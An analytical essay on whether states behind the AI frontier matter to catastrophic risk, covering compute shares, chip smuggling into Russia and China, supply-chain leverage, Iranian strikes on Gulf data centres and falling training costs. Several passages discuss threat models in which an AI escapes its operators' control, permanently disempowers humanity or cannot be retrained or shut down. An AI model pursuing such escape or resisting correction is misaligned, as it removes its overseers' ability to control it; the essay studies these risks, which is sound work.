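# The case that states far from the AI frontier are marginal to catastrophic risk

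## The argument and its premises

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence disagree about which countries matter to it. Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills millions of people or permanently removes human control over the future. The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, released or not. A frontier state is one whose companies or agencies build systems at the frontier or within months of it. In 2026 the United States and China are the only two. Some analysts infer that these two will decide whether an AI catastrophe happens, and that Russia, Iran, North Korea and other states far behind them hardly matter. Others reply that every additional actor with a dangerous capability makes misuse and accidents more likely, whoever developed the capability first.

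The states outside the leading pair have little in common. Mid-tier states, which include both Japan and Russia, can buy chips and employ AI engineers but cannot build a frontier system. Russia, Iran and North Korea are revisionist states, meaning that they seek to overturn the existing international order. Much of the literature instead discusses "middle powers", usually meaning friendly and prosperous countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), for instance, defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulation gives it some leverage over how companies deploy their models. North Korea has no such leverage, so a finding that middle powers cannot steer the AI race leaves open what a hostile government could do with the systems it gets.

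### Building a model and copying one

A modern AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the count at hundreds of billions to trillions. During training, an automated process adjusts these numbers on thousands of specialised chips until the model performs well. Running the finished model, called inference, takes much less computing power. One copy needs only a modest number of chips, although serving millions of users takes whole data centres. The computing power used for training or inference is called compute. Researchers measure training compute in arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and an estimate used by Scher and colleagues puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

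*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) put the cost of one frontier training run at 10 to 100 million dollars, and the cost of the chip cluster behind it at roughly ten times as much. If historical trends continue, a single run will cost 10 to 100 billion dollars within a decade.

Once a model is trained, its file costs almost nothing to copy. The developer may publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify, or a spy may steal it. A state can therefore obtain a system it could never have built. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developer to others, by any route. The lag is the time between the capability's first appearance at the frontier and its availability to some other group of actors. Much of the dispute is about how long the lag is and whether it is long enough.

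### The argument step by step

No single author sets out the whole case. The numbered form is a reconstruction from several of them, put as strongly as it will go:

1. Only the United States and China can build frontier systems.
2. Dangerous capabilities do not reach other states soon enough to matter.
3. When they do, defenders with stronger systems can contain them.
4. Fear of retaliation and the wish to survive restrain the states that hold them from catastrophic use.
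5. Loss of control starts at the frontier.

Therefore other states are marginal to catastrophic risk, and effort on AI safety governance should go to the two leaders. In the fifth premise, "loss of control" means a catastrophe in which an AI system pursues aims its operators did not intend and nobody can stop it.

The middle three of the argument's five premises each describe a different obstacle, so showing that one obstacle is weak is not enough to refute the conclusion. A mid-tier government that wanted to kill millions of people with AI would have to obtain the capability early, get it past defenders who have better systems, and be willing to live with the consequences. If each obstacle independently stopped nine attempts in ten, one attempt in a thousand would succeed.

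The independence of these obstacles is doubtful, though. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), the value of society's protective measures depends on how long a dangerous capability takes to spread to malicious or irresponsible actors after a laboratory discloses it to governments. If that is right, a short lag weakens two obstacles at once, because these actors get the capability early and before defenders have finished preparing.

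The premise about loss of control has less support. If a mid-tier state's system could escape its operators, deterrence would not help, because no government would have decided to release it.

### Where the argument comes from

Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, gave an early version of the first premise. They wrote that only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models, so they urged Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to start talks. Their precedent was the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow held a duopoly and shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from third parties. But they saw talks between the two countries as only a first step. They thought that AI was spreading too fast for lengthy negotiations and that the world would eventually need a global AI order, which is hard to reconcile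 with the view that all other states are marginal.

Later writers added a reason why the gap might never close, which is that AI could do AI research. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes a bipolar AI world and argues in *The AI Balance of Power* that if advanced models can speed up the development of their successors, middle powers "will never be able to catch up". He treats this as one scenario and says that superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence in every field, is not a given. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes the same process, in which a small lead compounds into a large one. Some expect it to end with one state gaining a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to indefinitely secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power. A newsletter post from Forethought goes furthest, with an example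 in which the United States produces 99% of world output and middle powers are "left in the dust" by default.

*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens, 2025) gives the fullest model of such a race. It assumes that no international arrangement prevents dangerous development. In the model, once AI automates the bottlenecks of AI research, every strategically important capability depends on how good an actor's strongest AI is at AI research. The leader's advantage widens rapidly and converts into overwhelming military power. Superpowers can see this coming, so they race. One of them may win and dominate the world permanently, or lose control of its systems, resulting in human extinction or permanent disempowerment. A superpower that realises it is losing may also attack the leader's AI programme while it still can, starting a war between major powers.

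Middle powers are close to bystanders in this model, because they lack the resources to compete and cannot force a superpower to stop. Amadori and colleagues consider exceptions. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea hold critical positions in the AI supply chain and could delay a programme by withholding what it needs, but a superpower would probably build its own supply chain within a few years. Some middle powers have significant nuclear arsenals and could threaten to use them, but Amadori and colleagues think this would deter poorly, because the trigger would be vague and there would be no options short of nuclear use. The remaining strategy, which they call the Vassal's Wager, is to ally with one superpower and hope it wins the race without a war and without losing control of its own AI. Even then, nothing would oblige the superpower to respect its ally's sovereignty.

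The argument depends on continued fast progress in AI, as its proponents acknowledge. If AI plateaus before it can decide a war between superpowers or escape human control, they list possible dangers but offer no detailed forecast. Weaker AI might still enable disruptive military capabilities, including some that break mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which an attacker can expect to be destroyed in return. Automation might concentrate power to an extreme degree, and persuasive systems might manipulate people on a massive scale. This is a large concession, because a plateau gives states behind the frontier time to catch up, and none of these dangers requires a superpower to cause it.

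Even with fast progress, the model covers only who can win the race or halt it. The argument also depends on whether a government that has lost could still kill millions of people with an older system, which the model does not address.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach the same short list of contestants by considering resources. A first superintelligence project would need AI laboratories, data centres and chip factories, which limits it to "well-resourced states", namely the United States with its allies, and perhaps China. They oppose the proposal that the United States should race for superintelligence as it once raced for the atomic bomb. They accept the proposal's two assumptions, that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed and put their own survival first, but argue that these assumptions make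 the race ruinous. A rival that expects to be defenceless against the winner has reason to attack first. Losing control is most dangerous with a system that can overwhelm every military, and the very fast progress that would produce such a system leaves little time to work out how to control it. Whoever commands it within the United States could also override American democracy.

Katzke and Futerman model the choice as a game between two states. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one that held back gets 0. Each state therefore wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races, which makes the game a trust dilemma. (In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be better whatever the other side did.) If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth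 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. The payoffs are only illustrative, but they show why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. The number of players also matters. If a third state could build superintelligence too, *p* would be the chance that both of the others hold back, which is lower.

Other parts of the same paper count against the view that everyone else is marginal. Katzke and Futerman name Russia next to China as a nuclear-armed adversary that could rationally see an American project as a threat to its existence, and that might attack data centres or chip plants before the project is complete. Russia could do that without frontier AI. They also think sophisticated states may be able to steal model weights despite stringent security. In a footnote, they argue that if progress is gradual, its benefits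 will spread across borders, so a state won't need to be at the technological frontier to stay competitive.

Some newer work still focuses on the two powers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that unless the superpowers cooperate, AI itself may win the race and all of humanity may lose.

### The counter-argument

The reply is based on who holds a capability, regardless of who invented it. A catastrophe needs someone who has the means and uses them badly or carelessly, so, other things being equal, the chance of one grows with the number of holders. The political scientist James Fearon makes a related case in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He doubts that even AI at or above human level across most tasks would end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. He sees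 the main threat in the "democratization" of weapons of mass destruction, as individuals and small groups gain the ability to make biological, chemical and radiological weapons. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, centres on a deal between the United States and China, but hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, quotes a warning from it against publishing frontier weights, on the grounds that removing the safeguards from an open-weight model is trivial and that biological weapons strongly favour the attacker. On this view, a state two years behind the frontier can do what the frontier could do two years ago, and if that included serious help with a pandemic weapon, the state has that help even if better AI exists elsewhere. One participant in a survey of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), wrote that once such capabilities proliferate,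 "containment becomes infeasible", which directly contradicts the third premise.

### Four routes to catastrophe

The two sides often have different events in mind, which may involve misuse, accidents, loss of control or war between great powers. In misuse, someone deliberately uses AI to cause mass death, for example with an engineered pathogen. In an accident, a system or its operators fail badly, though nobody meant harm and the system had no aims of its own, as when an air-defence network misreads its sensors and fires.

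The lag, the strength of defences and the restraint of governments all affect the risk of misuse. That restraint does not prevent accidents, because the threat of retaliation deters only deliberate acts. Nor would it stop a terrorist group that obtained a model some government had bought, stolen or published. Frontier states could also cause accidents. Miles Brundage, in the same collection as Fearon, argues that fierce competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, with worse consequences as the systems improve.

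Loss of control depends on the first and last premises, about who can build frontier systems and whether only those systems can escape.

The argument does not cover the war route well. All five premises are about who has dangerous AI, but a nuclear-armed state can start a war because someone else has it or is about to, as in Katzke and Futerman's Russian case. The fourth premise comes closest to covering this, but a superintelligence project threatens to eliminate the nuclear deterrence that is supposed to keep everyone restrained.

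How much weight each route gets depends on what one counts as a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues list economic upheaval, war, misuse and AI-enabled oppression as possible sources of unprecedented disasters, but say humanity could probably survive them. They regard superintelligent systems that permanently disempower humanity as the greater and more irreversible danger. A reader who cares only about outcomes of that last kind will put nearly all the weight on loss of control, so whether the argument succeeds will depend on its fifth premise. A reader who counts millions of deaths as a catastrophe will give full weight to misuse and war as well. These two readers could agree on every fact about the spread of AI and still disagree about whether North Korea is marginal.

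### Three senses of "marginal"

Proponents of this case might mean different things by "marginal". A state can be marginal because only a small share of the total risk originates there, because changing its capabilities or conduct would change the total risk very little, or because the same money and diplomatic attention would reduce risk more elsewhere. The premises mostly support a claim about share, but the conclusion is about effect, and the advice to concentrate on the two leaders is about return on effort. The case therefore needs one argument to get from share to effect and another to get from effect to return on effort.

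The Netherlands is marginal in one sense but not in another. Hardly anyone expects it to build a superintelligence or a pandemic weapon, so its share of the risk is close to zero. But the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, which is why Amadori and colleagues count the Netherlands among the few states that could delay a superpower's AI programme. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 10%, that none of it originates in the Netherlands, and that a Dutch embargo would delay AI development long enough for safety work to reduce it to 9%. A tenth of the risk would then depend on what the Netherlands does, even though none of the risk originates there. An embargo might also raise the risk by provoking a confrontation, but that would not make the country marginal either. Whether lobbying the Dutch government is worthwhile also depends on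 how hard it is to persuade and how long its leverage lasts, which Amadori and colleagues estimate at a few years.

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, makes a similar distinction in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*. He grants that policy made where AI is developed has outsized influence over the entire world, but holds that the many countries without frontier systems matter greatly to how advanced AI affects people's lives.

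A state's effect on total risk also depends on what the frontier states are doing. A third country's attempt to build frontier AI changes little while the race continues, but after a halt it would determine how long the halt could last. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries halted without enforcing the halt globally, the next closest actor would catch up "likely in a couple of years". These estimates cover the time needed to reach the frontier as it then stood, and they say the distance from there to superintelligence is unclear. They also believe that a sufficiently worried coalition led by the United States and China could bring the remaining developers into an agreement or suppress them, so they too would begin with the two leaders.

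## Who can build the most capable systems

The first premise is true in 2026, when only American and Chinese companies build systems at or near the frontier. It is less clear how long this will last, or how much power it leaves to everyone else.

### Compute, talent and capital

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute run from about 5% to 15%, mainly because researchers count different things. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, sorted large clusters of AI chips by location and found that the United States had about 75% of their total performance in May 2025 and China had 15%. Epoch AI estimates in *GPU Clusters* that its dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, though it believes the distribution is broadly representative. It has since retired the dataset. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a cluster's location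 also doesn't show who uses it, because companies rent out computing power remotely.

China's share of the world's AI compute is much smaller when counted by owner. Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of it at the end of 2025, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned more than 70%. Google alone owned about a quarter, equal in peak speed to 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. These figures leave out chips smuggled into China and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

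Smuggling explains much of the gap between the estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If Google's 5 million is a quarter of the world total, the total is about 20 million and Chinese companies officially own a little over 1 million. Adding the smuggled chips raises China's share to 8–9%. This is close to Epoch AI's newer estimate from customs records, in which about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips, and 72% in the United States.

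Training compute is the measure closest to the premise, since a country can host many chips without training anything on them. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the estimated training compute of notable models by country and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. One exception below the frontier is a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco, which Epoch AI lists at roughly 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, not far below Claude 3 Opus, a leading American model of early 2024. But the largest publicly estimated training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI, about 45 times as much as Aramco's.

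Chinese companies stay within months of the frontier with perhaps a tenth of the world's compute. China's position in chipmaking is weaker still. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

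If a tenth of the world's compute is enough for China, it might be enough for another rich bloc. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that the European Union hosts less than 5% of the world's compute, and that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic. That site cost about $35 billion, which European governments could raise if they wanted to.

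Rich democracies far from the frontier would have trouble building large data centres quickly. In June 2025 OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas received its first chips, and the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its plan for AI "gigafactories". By December the Texas site was running about 100,000 advanced chips, and the Commission had not yet issued its formal call for proposals. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes 24 months from approval to operation in the United States and 42 in Germany, mostly because of permits and grid connections. The premise that these democracies cannot build the most capable systems therefore depends partly on policy, which could change. Even so, they would not catch up soon, because the gigawatt-scale sites planned in France and Australia would at best match what the leading companies had built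 years earlier.

Talent and money are concentrated too. Segal writes that the United States attracts the most talented AI researchers, while China trains close to half of the world's top tier. In 2024 American organisations produced forty notable models, Chinese ones fifteen and European ones three. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or roughly 2% of American GDP. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of the year.

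### The chips and models of Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russia's AI software market was worth about $318 million in 2025, as bne IntelliNews reported in *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026). Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in about three days. Russian companies' use of cloud-based AI chips grew by 507% in a year, but the most common chip among the companies surveyed is Nvidia's A4000, which is designed for office workstations.

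Russia has no advanced chip industry of its own, its supercomputers run on outdated processors, and sanctions bar it from buying Nvidia's best chips, according to a Reuters report that Хартия'97 relayed in *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (2026). In October 2026 a Russian government working group proposed allowing foreign AI chips in critical infrastructure and state systems, for lack of Russian ones, as the technology site CNews reported in *Иностранные графические процессоры допустят к работе на критической инфраструктуре и госсистемах России* (2026). The proposal runs against the government's aim of becoming independent of Western technology.

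Russia's flagship model, GigaChat, belongs to Sberbank, the country's largest bank. Tom's Hardware describes the bank's hardware as a mix of stockpiled Western chips, Chinese alternatives and Russian products that cannot yet compete. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, hopes to run GigaChat on Chinese chips, but Reuters noted in *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia's GigaChat AI model* (2026) that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are competing for the same supply. China is short of chips too, so Russia can expect to get only those that Chinese companies can spare.

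In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, the economist Aleksei Kiselev (2026) says he thinks Russia's trouble goes deeper than hardware, and he blames weak property rights, the war in Ukraine and the emigration of specialists. He calls GigaChat a niche product that mainly serves the Russian state. Russia evidently can produce people who build AI infrastructure on a large scale, but it has not kept them. The founder of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, now runs Nebius from the Netherlands and sells AI computing power to Microsoft.

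Nobody has published a full inventory of Russia's AI chips, but one large shipment is well documented. Trade records analysed by Bloomberg, and summarised in Militarnyi's *Indian Pharmaceutical Company Linked to $300M Electronics Shipment to Russia*, show that an Indian drug company exported 1,111 Dell AI servers to Russia between April and August 2024. Specifications confirm that 998 of them contained H100s, with eight chips per server, for a total of 7,984.

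An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision that developers commonly use for training. Suppose that someone connected all the chips in one cluster, that they ran at 40% of peak speed, which is typical of a large training run, and that the run lasted 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds. (GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, according to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*.) The total is then:

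7,984 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about 5.5% of the 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4, and the same chips would need five years to complete the run. This comparison overstates Russia's relative capacity, because xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, an undisclosed run in late 2026 would be about ten times as large as Grok 4's, and the Russian share would be about half a percent.

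By the same arithmetic, Russia would need about 145,000 H100s to match Grok 4's training run in 100 days. At the price of the Indian shipment, roughly $34,000 per chip, they would cost about $5 billion, far less than Russia spends on its military each year. Smugglers have already brought several times that many chips into China, so Russia could in principle buy and smuggle in enough. But CNews reported in *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) that unofficial imports of AI servers into Russia had fallen sharply. Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs* describes an older plan to build up to ten supercomputers by 2030, each with 10,000 to 15,000 H100s. If Russia built all ten at the top of that range and could train a single model across them, it could repeat Grok 4's training run five years after the original.

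The final training run also uses only part of the compute needed to develop a frontier model. Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), notes that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, not final runs. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the smallest of the five American developers Epoch AI covers, used about 615,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025. The Indian shipment is 1.3% of that.

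There is much less public information about Iran and North Korea, and neither country has announced a model anywhere near the frontier. Kiselev describes a boom in Iranian technology companies in the 2010s, when sanctions kept foreign competitors away. The boom ended when members of the elite expropriated the successful firms, and many entrepreneurs gave up. That is a reason to doubt that Iran will develop a competitive AI industry, but it is little evidence of what a military programme could do with a few thousand chips.

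All three states could use more chips than they have within their borders. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that a government under export controls doesn't need to have the chips at home, because it can remotely use a data centre in another country. Remote access makes small and medium-sized projects easier to hide. It helps much less at the frontier, where a customer would have to rent well over 100,000 chips for months without anyone checking its identity.

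### Leverage over the frontier

Countries that cannot build frontier systems may still be able to slow down those that can. A handful of companies control each step in making an AI chip. ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the circuits. Japanese companies make the light-sensitive chemicals that coat the silicon and much of the equipment that applies them. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced silicon for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon and joins the processor to its memory. The memory, called high-bandwidth memory, comes mainly from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung.

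China's difficulties are the best evidence that this kind of leverage works. IFP, an American think tank, attributes the bottlenecks in Chinese chip production to US and allied controls on chipmaking equipment. Memory is another obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would still produce only about 11% as much AI compute as Nvidia, because its chips would also be slower.

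Korea's leverage over China may not last, however. Epoch AI expects the gap to narrow from 73-fold to 11-fold by 2028 as Chinese memory production grows. This is consistent with Amadori and colleagues' view that a superpower could replace a supplier that cut it off within a few years.

All of this pressure has been on China, with American backing. Nobody has tried it on the United States, which would be harder. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in the chip supply chain as the United States, which also has leverage because the light source in ASML's most advanced machines comes from California. Still, an embargo on the United States would do damage quickly, because most of the chips in use are so new. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. Without new chips in 2025,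 OpenAI would have finished the year with less than a quarter of the computing power it had, unless it had taken existing chips from other users. An embargo would have left existing models running but interrupted the growth in computing power that each new generation depends on.

The Gulf states draw a different kind of leverage from land, energy and speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank the United Arab Emirates as the most attractive of ten countries for a new AI data centre, just ahead of the United States, because large projects in the Emirates take about 22 months. The Emirati company G42 plans to build a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners. Epoch AI very roughly projects that the campus would hold 20 million H100-equivalents around 2030, about as many as the world had at the end of 2025.

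A host government can tax, inspect and regulate a data centre, but it does not automatically control the models that foreign companies train there, and it still depends on foreign chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues nevertheless compare a large host to an oil exporter in OPEC. They think even a single-digit share of global supply could impose real costs if a government could credibly take it offline. The comparison slightly overstates the host's power, because oil earns money wherever it is sold, whereas an idle data centre full of ageing chips loses value every month. A host could carry out such a threat once, at great expense, and would then struggle to attract another investor.

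Iran has shown that a state can also take a data centre offline from outside. On 1 March 2026, during the war that followed American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon's cloud facilities in the Gulf. Amazon confirmed that two sites in the Emirates had been "directly struck" and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati cloud region went down, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The article cites the Uptime Institute's view that this was the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider. Kahn (2026) describes disruption to banking and payments.

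Iran's Revolutionary Guards then said they would target American companies in the region, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and Meta, and a day later the press reported another strike on Amazon's Bahrain site, according to Verdict's *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*. Iran's military also threatened OpenAI's planned Stargate site in the Emirates.

These strikes interrupted ordinary cloud services, but there is no sign that they delayed a frontier model. The threat of further strikes may matter more than the damage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf became nineteen times as expensive, reaching $5 million for $100 million of cover. In their short-war scenario, the Emirates fall slightly behind the United States as a place to build. In a prolonged war, they drop to sixth of the ten countries.

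Iran can therefore influence where companies build the next data centres, but it has much less influence over whether they build them, because more than 70% of AI compute is in the United States, out of reach of Iranian drones. Moving the Abu Dhabi campus to Texas would delay the project and cost its backers money, but it would barely change the total risk of catastrophe. Russia is in a stronger position because it has missiles that can reach any data centre in the world. Using them would mean attacking the territory of a nuclear power, so Russia's leverage depends on how far it is willing to escalate and hardly at all on its skill in AI.

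### Trading chips for access

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes that friendly middle powers use their place in the supply chain before they lose it. Liberal democracies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would keep supplying the United States with chips and equipment. In return, their companies would get frontier AI on the same terms as American companies, and their armed forces would get access comparable to that of the American military.

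The bargain needs a threat behind it, and the only serious one Forethought can find is selling to China instead, which it admits is far outside what governments will currently discuss. It also lists milder measures: hosting secure data centres for American developers, buying large stakes in them, and adopting their products so widely that cutting off access would hurt the developers too. Later, middle powers might demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access after building superintelligence.

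Forethought thinks access to AI might be enough to keep these countries prosperous, because AI needs factories, workers and specialist knowledge to create value, and most of those are outside the United States. If access is not enough, the countries' fallback is to insist that any superintelligence be designed to refuse to help the United States conquer or coerce other countries.

Forethought itself warns that the longer middle powers wait to press for the fallback, the less leverage they will have, because the United States will have moved further ahead economically and militarily. The fallback is also very hard to guarantee. The United States would be bound only if it could not retrain the system, replace it or shut it down by force, which amounts to permanently handing political and military power to an AI. Forethought compares checking such a commitment to predicting who would win a civil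 war.

Carrying out the threat to sell to China might also make everyone less safe. China is so short of chips that a sudden supply from Taiwan and South Korea could let it close much of the gap with the United States. Two evenly matched rivals might race harder, and Forethought itself lists extreme competition among the drawbacks of stronger middle powers. But the same suppliers could instead use their position to demand a slowdown. Either way, they would change the total risk substantially, and the effect could be largest in the next few years, before the superpowers have built replacements.

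### Suppliers and hostile states

The first premise is true of the supplier countries, which lack frontier AI. But this does not show that they are marginal, because their cooperation affects how fast the two frontier states can move.

The inference is much stronger for Russia, Iran and North Korea. None of them controls a comparable step in chip production, and Russia, apparently the best equipped of the three, has at most a tenth of the chips needed for a frontier training run. A large transfer of Chinese chips could change this, but China would have to give up compute that its own companies badly want. These states can affect the frontier mostly through destructive acts, such as bombing a data centre, which they could do without AI of their own.

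However, a state far behind the frontier can still build a powerful system. One smuggled shipment of chips could deliver 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, about seven times the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-R1, which was close to the frontier when it appeared in January 2025. If Russia could assemble those chips and a competent team in one place, it would have more than enough compute to train a similar model.

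## Falling training costs and when a mid-tier state can afford a dangerous model

A state that cannot train a frontier model today may be able to train an equally capable one in a few years, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance keeps falling. Training a program to label photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The second premise of the argument is that dangerous capabilities do not reach other states soon enough to matter. For states that train their own models, whether this is true depends on how fast costs fall and how much smaller their budgets are than the leader's.

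### How falling costs spread capabilities

The ImageNet figures come from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, who also built a simple model of the process. It starts with *i*, the money an actor spends on training compute. A function f_h, the price performance of hardware, converts money into a number of operations. Another function, f_a, the efficiency of algorithms, converts operations into performance *p*:

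p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how well a model predicts the next word of an unfamiliar text. A capability is a practical task the model can do, such as solving programming problems. Performance rises smoothly with compute, but a capability may appear abruptly once performance passes some level.

Each year, a given sum of money buys more computing operations, and each operation yields more performance. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better algorithms halved the compute needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

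More efficient training has two consequences. It lowers the spending needed to reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also raises the performance that a given budget buys, which they call the performance effect. Whatever makes an old capability cheaper for followers therefore also gives the leader a better model for the same money.

Pilz and colleagues consider three actors: a large investor at the frontier, a secondary actor with a substantial but smaller budget, and an individual or small research group. "Capability X" appears once a model's performance passes a certain level. At first, nobody can afford that level. One round of efficiency gains brings it within reach of the large investor, another brings it within reach of the secondary actor, and eventually the individual can afford it too. By then the large investor is far beyond X. A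 mid-tier state is in the position of the secondary actor.

Pilz and colleagues do not specify the shape of the curve, but a specific one helps show why the leader stays ahead. Suppose performance is p = k ln(E × i), where *k* is a constant, *i* is an actor's spending, and *E* is efficiency, which is the same for everyone. A leader that spends 100 times as much as a follower is then ahead by k ln(100) whatever the value of *E*, so efficiency gains improve both actors' performance without changing the gap between them.

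The gap closes if performance hits a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so even the best-funded laboratory can hardly improve on them, while the cost of matching them keeps falling. A ceiling can also be practical, as with a voice-controlled device that only needs to understand a fixed list of commands and gains nothing from a larger vocabulary. Catastrophic risk would depend on whether there is a ceiling on how useful a model can be for causing harm. If a model could already guide a trained team through every step of making a pathogen, a better model might add little, and a state that reached that level would be about as dangerous as the leader. Nobody knows whether AI has such a ceiling, or how near it is.

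### Spending and secrecy

So far the model assumes that each actor's spending stays constant, that all actors benefit equally from efficiency gains, and that they have only the AI systems they train themselves. Relaxing the first two assumptions helps the leader. The third ignores downloading and theft, which would let a state get a dangerous system without waiting for training costs to fall.

Leading AI developers spend far more than they did a few years ago. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a roughly ninetyfold increase in three years that few governments could match in any budget.

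Leading companies have also become more secretive. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Outsiders now learn of new methods mostly from leaks, from employees who change jobs, or by discovering them independently. Some leading companies also design their own chips, which probably makes their compute cheaper. If all this leaves a state's methods a year behind the leader's, the state gains each capability roughly a year later.

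Higher spending lets the leader develop new capabilities sooner, using amounts of compute that are further out of a follower's reach. It does not delay followers in reproducing a capability the leader already has, because the cost of doing so falls regardless of what the leader spends.

### How long a state would wait

Suppose that a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, somewhat less than Grok 4, and that a state can manage a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. About 1,000 H100 chips could complete that run in 90 days at 40% of their peak speed. At the price of the Indian shipment to Russia, the chips would cost about $34 million, which almost any government could pay.

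Let *g* be the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. After *t* years the requirement is 3 × 10²⁶ / gᵗ. The state can start training when this equals 3 × 10²⁴, which happens when gᵗ = 100, so

t = ln(100) / ln(g)

If *g* is 3, the wait is about 4.2 years. If *g* is 10 it is 2 years, and if *g* is 60 it is 1.1 years. The training run adds another three months. The same formula gives the waits for other budgets:

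| Hardware | Training compute (FLOP) | Wait at 3× a year | Wait at 10× a year | Wait at 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 for 90 days | 3 × 10²¹ | 10.5 years | 5 years | 2.8 years |
| 1,000 H100s for 90 days | 3 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
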